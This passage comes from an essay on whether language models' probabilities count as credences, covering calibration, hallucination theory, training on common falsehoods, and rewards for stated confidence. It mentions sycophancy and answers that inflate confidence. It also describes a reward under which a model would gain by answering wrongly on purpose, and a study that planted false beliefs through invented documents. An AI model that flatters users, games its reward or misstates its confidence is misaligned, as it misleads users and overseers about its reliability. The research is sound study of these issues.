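Cao and colleagues analyse a simple version of this process, in which a model goes off course whenever it generates a token that it saw only once in training. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, so the word of rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α. After training on m tokens, the chance of generating one of these rare tokens is then proportional to

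m^(1/α − 1)

For the short stories, α was about 1.1, so the exponent is −0.10, and reducing the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. For programs, α was 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33, so it would take about a thousand times as much. The measured exponents for model size were similar, around −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for programs, so larger models drift almost as much as smaller ones when they write prose.

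This result limits how far we can generalise from trivia, but it isn't strong evidence against credences. The entropy and the log loss come from different texts. Someone continuing a muddled story should be less sure of the next word than someone reading a good one, so high entropy may be a reasonable response to a strange passage. A story also has no correct next word, so there is usually no proposition to have a credence in.

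The drift fits Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation in two ways. A long passage of the model's own text is no longer in-distribution, and the adjustment that would correct the drift is hard to compute. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could calibrate a model's entropy without raising its log loss, by adjusting each possible token according to how uncertain the text after it would be. This adjustment again requires anticipating text the model hasn't written, but hundreds of tokens ahead instead of a few. The procedure is impractical because it needs separate predictors for every step and every candidate token.

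### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

Base models also make up facts. Kalai and Vempala prove that calibration requires this for some kinds of fact, though the two seem hard to reconcile. They define calibration for models that generate text freely. A model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it generates with a given probability appear with that same frequency, on average, in the text it learned from.

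Suppose a model's training text contains a million true statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of these birthdays appear only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of facts seen exactly once to estimate how often further text from the same source would contain new ones. In this case, about 20% of further statements would give birthdays that were not in the training text. A calibrated model must therefore give new birthdays in about 20% of its own birthday statements. It cannot work out what these birthdays are, so only about one in 365 of these statements will be true, and almost 20% of all its birthday statements will be false.

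The model could avoid this by repeating only birthdays it has seen. But it would then give them a total probability of 100%, although they make up only 80% of new text, and so it would be miscalibrated. The general result is

rate of false facts ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections are small when the training data is large and possible falsehoods far outnumber facts. The result doesn't apply to facts that appear many times, such as national capitals, or to those that follow from rules, such as sums. If models get these wrong, there must be another reason.

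In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid false statements by saying "I don't know" whenever neither supplied the answer, but it would not be calibrated to ordinary text. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found in simulations that, as predicted, false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its rate of false statements.

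These falsehoods are also compatible with semantic calibration. An ideally calibrated model asked for a birthday it has never seen would give each date of the year a probability of about 0.3%. Any single answer would almost certainly be false, but the model would not be confident in it. We therefore shouldn't infer from one made-up date that the model has a false belief about the birthday. If the model has any credence about the birthday, the spread of its answers is a better guide to that credence than a single date.

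But a person with such a low credence in every date would normally say she didn't know. A base model names a date anyway, because a date usually comes next in its training text. Its uncertainty affects how much its answers vary, but not whether it gives one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models trained to avoid false statements should be poorly calibrated in this text-matching sense. A model that declined to answer whenever its confidence was low would be using that confidence more as people use their credences, but its calibration would get worse by Kalai and Vempala's definition.

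## A model trained on a common falsehood

Suppose that in a base model's training text, "The capital of Australia is" is followed by "Sydney" 70% of the time and by "Canberra", the correct answer, 30% of the time. Log loss is lowest when the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7, so training makes the model calibrated about the text but wrong about Australia's capital. Whether that 0.7 is a credence depends on what function training on log loss gives the model's probabilities.

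### Scoring the text and scoring the truth

The true probability minimises expected log loss, but here it is the probability of a word in a text. A model that gives "Sydney" 0.7 has an average loss of −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, or 0.61 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Someone who knew the truth might have a credence of only 0.05 that Sydney is the capital. If the model gave the word "Sydney" that probability, its average loss would be 2.11 nats. The ranking reverses if we score the claim that Sydney is the capital, which is false every time:

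| Probability given to Sydney | Average log loss on the text | Log loss on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 1.20 |
| 0.05 | 2.11 | 0.05 |

Training on another proper scoring rule would not help. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained models on the Brier score and found that this often improved their translations and summaries. But on our text, the expected squared penalty is 0.21 for giving the falsehood a probability of 0.7 and 0.63 for giving it 0.05, so this rule also favours the falsehood.

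A geographer who had studied the same text would also give "Sydney" 70% if we asked her to guess the next word. She would have a credence of 0.7 that the text says "Sydney" and perhaps 0.05 that Sydney is the capital. Training scores the model only on the next word.

### The argument for credence

The case for treating a base model's probabilities as credences has three premises:

1. A proper scoring rule rewards probabilities that match the evidence.
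2. Training on such a rule selects internal states because they produce such probabilities, so producing them is what the states are for.
3. Tracking evidence is a large part of what credences do.

If all three are true, the states that produce a base model's probabilities do much of what credences do, and calibration is a sign that they do it well.

The argument is stronger than it first looks, because log loss rewards more than memorised frequencies. Suppose 20% of the passages about Australia come from careful writers, who always write "Canberra", and 80% from careless ones, who write "Sydney" 87.5% of the time. That makes 70% overall. A model that could tell the two groups apart would cut its average loss from 0.61 to 0.30. Usually it can only look for clues in the passage, and the best probability for "Sydney" then changes with each clue:

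| Earlier in the passage | Chance that the writer is careful | Best probability for "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| No clue | 20% | 70% |
| A fact that careful writers always get right and careless ones get right half the time | 33% | 58% |
| A mistake that careful writers never make | 0% | 87.5% |

Bayes' theorem gives these numbers, so a model that learned to produce them would be updating on evidence the way a rational person updates her credences.

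Something like this happens in small experiments. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks of the kind used in language models on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The networks' internal activity came to encode the probability of each hidden state, given the sequence so far, as well as information about the future beyond the next token. Goldstein and Levinstein say that this activity in effect represents the network's credences about the hidden state.

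In our example, however, the hidden state is the kind of writer. The model's probabilities respond to evidence about who is writing and what they will write next, and nothing in the table is evidence about where the Australian parliament sits.

### When text tracks the truth

Most writers know the capital of France, and they write "Paris" because Paris is the capital. A model that tracks what people write therefore also tracks many facts about the world. Several recent papers help explain where such a model fails to track the facts.

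Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, separates the lowest loss a model can achieve into two parts:

lowest loss = uncertainty that remains even if the state of the world is known + cost of treating different states of the world alike

Suppose a fact is equally likely to be true or false, and that writers say "yes" to it 70% of the time if it is true and 30% if it is false. A model that distinguishes the two cases has a loss of 0.61. A model that treats them alike must give "yes" a probability of 50% in both, which raises the loss by 0.08 to 0.69. If writers said "yes" 70% of the time either way, ignoring the difference would not raise the loss. Dalla Riva proves that the increase is zero exactly when the model treats alike only those states of the world that lead to the same text. Log loss therefore rewards a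 model for distinguishing truth from falsehood only where the difference affects what people write.

Suppose half the writers answer a question correctly and the rest are split evenly among ten different mistakes. The right answer then makes up 50% of the answers and each mistake only 5%, so a model can favour the right answer because it is the most common, without preferring truth. If the rest all make the same mistake, that mistake is as common as the right answer.

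Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training gives models a preference for truth beyond matching the frequencies in their data. Krestnikov trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability a model gave to it and to every error that could have been generated for that problem. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution a 50% share. When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. Krestnikov attributes this shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

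One exception to this pattern was another single false rule, which did slightly worse than the correct answer. The correct answer got 55.6% in the largest of these models. But in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share still fell from about 55% to 43% when the model could learn which error the text would contain. A popular misconception is more like a single false rule than like random mistakes.

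Falsehoods also tend to occur together. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore lower its loss by assigning higher probability to others. The language model Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending of a factual sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's internal activity in the direction that separates true sentences from false ones tended to raise the probability of the correct ending.

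So the model has a state that distinguishes true sentences from false ones and affects what it writes. But Ravfogel and colleagues explain how such a state arises using a simplified model in which the "true" answer is the one that appears most often for a given subject. A model that learned this way from our text would treat "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as false.

Real text also contains indirect evidence about which city is the capital. Reports of parliamentary debates, embassy addresses and politicians' travel plans all make more sense if Canberra is the seat of government, and a model that represented this would predict them better. The best predictor of everything people write about Australia would probably represent both the truth and the popular mistake. Its probability of 0.7 for "Sydney" would then reflect only the mistake, and we would have to look elsewhere in the model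 for anything like a credence about the capital.

### Truth as the standard of belief

Hofweber and colleagues would say that even this inner state isn't a belief. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, but point out that representing something isn't always believing it. If you imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with your imagining just because you aren't, but if you believe it, your belief is defective because it is false, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen. In their view, a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.

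A different standard applies to the states of a base model. Developers adjust them to predict text, so a state works properly as long as it leads to good predictions. The state that produces 0.7 for "Sydney" works perfectly. Hofweber and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that has learned an accurate picture of the world. The model has this picture because it helps with prediction, and if a simpler, false picture had predicted the text better, the model would have been no worse for having it.

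This is also a problem for attributing credences, since a credence is the strength of a belief. Hofweber and colleagues define a number that could serve as a model's credence: the probability of some form of "yes" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no", as in the earlier calculation about *Fight Club*. We can calculate this number for any model, but it measures the strength of a belief only if the model has beliefs.

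They also conclude that base models need not be coherent, because people write incoherent things. Suppose people answer "yes" 70% of the time when asked whether Sydney is Australia's capital, and 60% of the time when asked whether Canberra is. The model minimizes log loss by giving "yes" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, but these can't both be sensible credences about the capital, because Australia has only one. Joyce's argument that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate assumes that the aim is to be close to the truth. When the aim is to predict people's answers, making these probabilities coherent makes the predictions less accurate.

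Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways a model's states could acquire truth as their standard. Developers can train a base model further with human ratings that reward true answers, as many do for chatbots. They can connect the model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of the camera. Or they can choose the training text for its truth. Hofweber and colleagues aren't sure any of these is enough, since raters reward what they believe to be true, and a camera records how things look.

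For the last route, Hofweber and colleagues say that the text must be true by design, not just by accident. Suppose two developers train identical models on identical text, which one chose for its accuracy and the other for its low price. Oddly, only the first model would be a candidate for having beliefs, even though the training steps and the finished models are the same. The purpose seems to belong to the developer, as the relabelled thermometer's purpose belongs to the clinic. The other two routes don't have this problem, because the ratings and the camera images affect what happens inside the model.

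### Eliciting credences and selecting states

The first premise of the argument for credence is that a proper scoring rule rewards probabilities that match the evidence. This can mean two things, and part of the argument's appeal comes from conflating them.

Bruno de Finetti, I. J. Good and Leonard Savage, who helped found the modern theory of subjective probability, used scoring rules to elicit credences. Suppose we ask an adviser for the probability that the next word will be "Sydney", and pay her more the lower her log loss. If her credence is p, her expected loss is lowest when she reports p. So if she wants to be paid well, she reports p, and we can infer her credence from her report.

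Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a language model's parameters to lower the loss, relies on the same algebra, but here p is how often "Sydney" comes next in the text. When training succeeds, q equals that frequency. We can draw a conclusion about credences from the algebra only in the adviser's case, because p is a credence only in that case.

Suppose an adviser is 90% sure that the next word will be "Sydney", when in fact it is the next word in only 70% of such passages. She reports 0.9 and expects an average loss of 0.33, but over many passages her loss averages 0.76. The scoring rule still elicited her honest opinion, as it was designed to. Gradient descent, by contrast, would have moved a model from 0.9 to 0.7, whether or not the 0.9 was anyone's opinion.

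Descriptions of model training often assume that a model has beliefs to report. Shao and colleagues, for example, write that a strictly proper rule "encourages models to report their true beliefs or probabilities".

Jessica Hullman's satire *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) mocks audiences who object to every word a speaker uses about models, but its speaker rightly concedes one point. Although developers train models with scoring rules, it isn't clear that a model would respond to a scoring rule in its prompt, since it doesn't experience rewards as a person does. Researchers could test this by telling a model that its forecasts will be scored by an improper rule that rewards exaggeration, such as a penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome. A model that exaggerated under this rule but not under the Brier score would be behaving like the adviser, though a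 base model might do so only because people in textbooks answer such questions that way.

Selection may still produce credences, but the mathematics of proper scoring doesn't establish that it does, so the argument depends more on its second premise.

### What selection can give a state

Some philosophers hold that a state gets its function from a history of selection. According to Ruth Millikan, a heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function because the noise didn't help the animals survive. Dretske holds that learning can give states functions in the same way within one lifetime, and Nicholas Shea also counts learning from feedback among the processes that can give a system functions.

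Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a language model counts as a selection process. Parameters that reduce prediction error tend to stay and others change, much as useful traits persist in a population. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and gradient descent is not, since a system produced by either process can succeed or fail at what it was selected for.

All this leaves open what the states of a base model were selected for. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) answers that pretraining strengthens a tendency to produce probable continuations. These are often true, but nothing in pretraining detects when one is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, likewise doubt that the function of predicting the next token can make a state answerable to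 the world, and consider later training on human feedback as a better source. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also finds it hard to identify a suitable function in pretraining.

A defender of credences could reply that functions belong to general mechanisms, not to single outputs. Perhaps the model has a mechanism that stores capital cities. The training text is right about almost every country, and in those cases the mechanism lowers the loss because it stores the real capital. Its function would then be to track capitals even when it malfunctions and outputs "Sydney", just as a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping.

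For countries other than Australia, "it stores the capital" and "it stores what people call the capital" describe the mechanism equally well. Philosophers discuss a similar problem about toads, which snap at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Karen Neander takes the toad's perceptual state to represent something small, dark and moving, whereas Millikan would say that it represents food. On Millikan's view, a toad that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, because swallowing pellets never helped toads survive. By contrast, every "Sydney" that the model predicted in the training text lowered its loss, so training strengthened its tendency to produce the falsehood. Only the description on which the mechanism stores what people call the capital explains what training did for both Australia and France.

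Selection theories therefore give the output probability the function of matching text, and the 0.7 does this successfully. If it is a credence at all, it is about which word comes next.

### Brains selected for survival

If a state can't be a belief because selection kept it for some other purpose, that may seem to imply that people have no beliefs either. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and didn't select for truth as such. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar objection to the claim that language models are only trained to predict words. They argue that human thinking also involves a great deal of statistical pattern learning, and we don't conclude that people understand nothing.

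Selection for survival can favour inaccurate states. Suppose one rustle in ten comes from a predator, and an animal loses 1 unit of fitness by running away and 100 by being caught. It loses 10 on average by staying put, so it should run. It will run whether its credence in a predator is 10% or 90%. In a simulation that Dalla Riva cites, Hoffman and colleagues found that selection on a single task generally favours states that misrepresent the world.

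But animals make more than one decision. Suppose the only way to avoid the predator is to abandon a good feeding ground, a loss of 50. An animal with a credence of 10% rightly stays, while one with a credence of 90% leaves and is worse off. Being accurate is often the easiest way for a state to serve many purposes. According to Dalla Riva, simulations by Berke and colleagues found that selection on many tasks reverses the earlier result and favours accurate states.

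This applies to base models too, because predicting text involves an enormous number of tasks. A state that represents Canberra as the seat of government helps a model predict both embassy addresses and travel plans, and it helps because Canberra is the seat of government. Hofweber and colleagues would reply that such a state is still only a means to predicting text. But a heart that doesn't pump blood is defective, even though pumping blood is only a means to survival. If accurate perception can be a function of brains because it helped animals to survive, accurate representation can be a function of a model's inner states because it helped to predict text.

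The objection of Hofweber and colleagues therefore seems to us too strong as a claim about every state in a base model, though it is right about the output probabilities. Training rewards output probabilities that match the text even where the text is wrong, whereas an animal that mistakes a predator for a bush is no better off if its neighbours would make the same mistake. People do sometimes benefit from sharing a popular error, for instance by fitting in, but they also need accurate beliefs for practical tasks such as finding their way to parliament.

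When a base model has been trained on a common falsehood, the calibration of its outputs is poor evidence about the inner states that might deserve to be called credences. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 after "The capital of Australia is" but completes sentences about parliament, ministers and embassies as though Canberra were the capital, those other completions are the evidence of what it takes to be true. Its calibration on the original sentence would be the same if it had completed the others differently.

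### Tracking evidence and guiding action

The third premise was that tracking evidence is a large part of what credences do. Another large part is guiding action, as when a credence in rain leads someone to take an umbrella. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's definition of believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it were true. A state that tracked evidence perfectly but affected no choices would not meet this definition.

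Pretraining on text doesn't directly reward a model for guiding action. The passage continues as its author wrote it whatever the model predicts, so the model's predictions don't cause anything to happen in the world. Training can favour an internal state because it improves next-token prediction, but not because it helps someone get to the right city.

Training indirectly rewards a model for connecting beliefs and desires with actions, because people write about what other people do. In a story, a tourist who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital and wants to see parliament will book a flight to Sydney. To predict this, a model has to connect a belief and a desire with an action, but the belief is the tourist's. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) discusses a proposal by Jacob Andreas that a language model has no beliefs of its own and only simulates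 the people who might have written the text. Such a model would have the tourist fly to Sydney and the ambassador fly to Canberra, but would have no belief of its own about where parliament is.

Hase and colleagues also tested how far training on text produces states that work together as credences should. They trained a small model on 204 million tokens about imaginary facts, some of which were linked. For example, people who studied in a certain place were more likely to have certain occupations. The model memorised over 90% of the 100,000 facts. They then changed one fact at a time with a little further training. When a change should have altered the answer to a linked question, such as a person's occupation, the model gave the new answer 1% of the time. Even on facts about other people, which the changes didn't concern, its probabilities differed from those of an ideal Bayesian by about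 24 percentage points on average. The model had only 83 million parameters, and Hase and colleagues expect that larger ones might do better.

A larger model did better when it had more to learn from. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false facts to Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, by training it on 40,000 invented documents that took the falsehood for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The training used the same kind of loss as pretraining. One falsehood was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then gave the model tasks in which the falsehood mattered but wasn't mentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance.

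The model used most of the 24 falsehoods it had learned in its work. It usually kept to them even after the researchers told it that its recent training had been false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. It kept to glaring falsehoods less reliably. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. Falsehoods that the researchers put in the prompt instead also affected the model's work, but it often gave them up under pressure.

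This is good evidence that loss on text can determine what a model acts on, even though it never scores an action. It doesn't show that such loss can make a model act in the first place. Slocum and colleagues started from a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, so it was disposed to carry out tasks before it was trained on the documents about cakes. Repeating the experiment on the base model would help to separate these two effects. If the base model gave "450" a high probability in recipes but still wrote oven code with the old temperature, the documents would have changed its predictions about recipes and little else.

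## Chat models and models rewarded for accurate confidence

Pretraining rewards a model only for matching text, but developers who turn a base model into a chatbot can reward it for other things. Rewarding the answers people prefer often makes calibration worse. Calibration improves a great deal when developers reward the model for stating confidence that fits how often it is right, but it remains unclear whether the stated numbers report credences.

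### Before and after preference training

In preference training, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to give the kinds of answer people choose. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known figures on calibration. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and took the probability of each letter from A to D as the model's confidence in that option. The pretrained model had an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training the error was 0.074, about ten times as large. Both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so GPT-4 hadn't become worse at answering.

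Post-training has several stages, and this comparison doesn't show which one worsened calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model, and the second had further training on example conversations, using the same log loss as pretraining. The third was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers and found that the first two versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which they call "significantly miscalibrated".

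Other studies disagree about which training stage harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that training on example instructions significantly damaged calibration, and that preference training afterwards made little difference. The damage was greater when the examples were synthetic and poorly matched to real data. Damage from instruction training is compatible with the theory behind base-model calibration, because log loss calibrates a model only to the kind of text it trains on. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), preference training slightly lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's calibration error on science questions (from 0.09 to 0.07) and commonsense questions (from 0.21 to 0.17), but its accuracy rose by about as much.

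In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) report calibration errors for newer models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Averaged over seven tasks, the error ranged from 0.11 for GLM-4 to 0.26 for the smallest Gemma 3 model. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data. The ranking score below is the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

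| Further training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0.163 | 0.81 |
| Log loss on correct answers | 82% | 0.034 | 0.88 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81% | 0.135 | 0.81 |
| DPO | 81% | 0.117 | 0.79 |

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, neither reinforcement learning nor DPO raised the calibration error, which supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that reward-based training degrades confidence. But the starting model's developer had already trained it with reinforcement learning, so much of the damage may have come earlier. The clearest result is that training with log loss on correct answers corrected most of the miscalibration.

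The starting model's confidence was also usually either very low or very high. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions for which it did so from 25% to 31%, so only about 6% of its answers had a confidence between those values. Its confidence was at least 90% for 69% of the questions, although it got just 54% of them all right. After training on correct answers, about 82% of its answers had a confidence between 10% and 90%.

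### Why rewards produce overconfidence

Suppose a model gives one answer to a certain kind of question 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and these are also the chances that each answer is right. Its agreement is then calibrated. If developers reward it with 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, it earns an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points by continuing to vary its answers, but 0.70 by always giving the likelier one. Training therefore pushes agreement towards 100%, even though the likelier answer is still right only 70% of the time.

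DPO reaches a similar result in a different way. It does use log loss, but the loss scores predictions about which answer people prefer. DPO derives those predictions from how far the model has moved from its starting point:

odds that people prefer A to B = (current odds of A over B / starting odds of A over B)^β

The setting β limits how far training moves the model from its starting probabilities. Suppose the model starts with 70% on A and 30% on B, people prefer A in 70% of comparisons, and β is 0.5. The loss is lowest when the model's odds on A are 7/3 × (7/3)², or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The implied predictions about people's preferences are then perfectly calibrated, but if A is right only 70% of the time, the model's probability for A is 23 points too high.

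### Two readings of the drop in calibration

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model has no beliefs because truth isn't the standard for its states. They say a model could acquire that standard in one way through training on human ratings that reward true answers. But calibration often gets worse during training on human ratings, so either calibration is poor evidence of credence, or this training doesn't aim at truth closely enough to produce beliefs.

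The argument for blaming the calibration measure, rather than the model's credences, compares the model to a quiz show contestant. If she is 70% sure of an answer, she will give it every time the host asks, but we wouldn't conclude that she is certain. Similarly, once a model is rewarded for its answers, how often it gives an answer partly reflects which answer earns the most reward. We should therefore expect calibration to drop even if the model has accurate credences.

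GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA also fit this reading. The questions in this test have popular but false answers, such as "you can't teach an old dog new tricks". OpenAI found that the base model did only slightly better on them than GPT-3.5, while the post-trained model did much better. So the same post-training that raised the calibration error on MMLU made GPT-4 less likely to repeat common falsehoods. If post-training made the base model in the earlier example answer "Canberra" every time, the model would match its training text less well but be closer to the truth.

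Some information about GPT-4's chance of being right also remained after post-training. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that the probabilities GPT-4 stated in words were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after a temperature correction. Researchers who looked only at the token probabilities would have underestimated how well the model could assess its answers.

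Defenders of calibration can reply that preference training rewards what people like, which isn't always what is true. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, favour answers that express high confidence, whatever their quality. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to sycophancy, in which a model shifts its confidence to agree with the user. It also notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, more than an honest admission of ignorance. On this reading, poor calibration correctly indicates that training has not made truth the standard for the model's answers.

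We can test this reply by replacing the raters with an answer key. Developers of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, commonly give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a base model with 7 billion parameters this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. But when the researchers asked the trained model for its confidence, its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37 and its ranking score was 0.50, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

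This reward depends only on whether answers are correct, not on whether raters like them, and the model still became no better calibrated than a program that is always certain. Rewarding truth more directly is therefore not enough to produce calibration. The reward ignores confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows. If such training gives a model beliefs, there is no particular reason to expect its degrees of belief to be accurate.

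We think the first reading is right about token probabilities and agreement after reward training. Their miscalibration is weak evidence against credences, because the reward would produce it whether or not a system had them. The second reading may still be right about preference training, because a model can learn to please raters without learning to be correct.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

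Developers can also score the confidence a model expresses. An early example, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), trained a Llama 2 model to write paragraphs containing phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of". A simulated reader used each paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. For example, the reward is −0.51 if the reader gives the correct diagnosis 60%, and −3.00 if the reader gives it 5%. The trained model was significantly better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. This held for scientific and biomedical questions, and for biographies, which were not part of the training.

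Damani and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward combines correctness with the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
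| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Stating 70% maximizes the average reward because the Brier score is proper. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best possible average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. An absurd answer given with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its reward would be zero.

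Log loss doesn't have this advantage. If it replaced the Brier score in the formula, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score at best 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would still score 0. The model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic reward but avoids the problem by fixing the answer first and training the model only on the confidence it then states, from 0 to 10.

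The table shows the results on questions like those in training and on other questions. It compares Damani and colleagues' model with the same base model trained only on correctness, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model with the original chat model.

| Study | Test questions | Calibration error without the confidence reward | With it | Ranking score without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
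| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA (as in training) | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Damani and colleagues | Six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Trivia (as in training) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Medical exams | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Commonsense questions | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

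The low calibration errors on familiar questions aren't surprising, because training fitted the stated numbers to outcomes, much as the clinic fitted its tape to infections. The ranking scores are more informative because they improved on every set of questions, including the commonsense ones, where the calibration error didn't fall. As in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones carried over to new subjects more reliably than calibration did.

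Part of the result on HotpotQA may come from a simple cue. To create uncertainty, Damani and colleagues took two thirds of the questions and removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each one. A model could learn to lower its confidence whenever the remaining paragraphs didn't mention something in the question. This cue would be useless on trivia questions that come without paragraphs, which may help explain why the calibration error was seven times as high on the other datasets.

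Researchers have continued to build on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its final answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) starts from Damani and colleagues' reward and aims to train models to reason about a distribution of answers rather than a single one.

Rewarding models for accurate confidence avoids one objection to attributing credences to base models, that log loss scores text rather than truth. If a model says the capital of Australia is Sydney and states 70% confidence, the Brier term subtracts 0.49 points, even if many people make the same mistake. The best confidence in that answer is 0%. Selection theories should therefore give the stated number the function of matching how often answers are correct, at least according to the answer key. That is close to what we might want from a credence. But the training selects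 the model's statements, and an internal state behind them might have a different function or not exist.

### Imitating a calibrated speaker

A model might also state well-calibrated numbers because it is imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street cite a warning by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) that such a model could still be dishonest in a sense. Its "90%" would then be evidence of how a calibrated person talks, but not of the model's own confidence.

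However, simple imitation would often fail to produce calibrated answers. Suppose a doctor gets 90% of a set of medical questions right and says she is 90% sure of each answer. A model that copies her way of speaking but gets only 60% right will be 30 points overconfident. To sound calibrated about its own answers, the model has to imitate someone who knows exactly as much as it does, which requires information about which of its answers are likely to be right.

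A model could also lower its confidence on many questions it gets wrong by copying how people hedge, without any information about itself. People hedge more on hard questions, and questions that are hard for people are often hard for models. The best test cases are questions where the model and people differ in what they find hard, such as a question about an obscure fact that appears often in the model's training text, or a puzzle that looks easy but that the model usually fails. Copying human hedging wouldn't explain the small advantage that Kadavath and colleagues' models had in predicting their own successes.

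Rewarding accurate confidence makes imitation a less likely explanation, because the reward depends on the model's own answers. A model that copied the doctor's 90% while getting 60% right would earn 0.27 points per question, compared with 0.36 for saying 60%, so training would move it away from the doctor's numbers. But the objection still applies in another form, because the model may have learned to attach a number to certain features of a question and an answer, as the clinic attached percentages to heights of mercury.

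### Eliciting a number and measuring a credence

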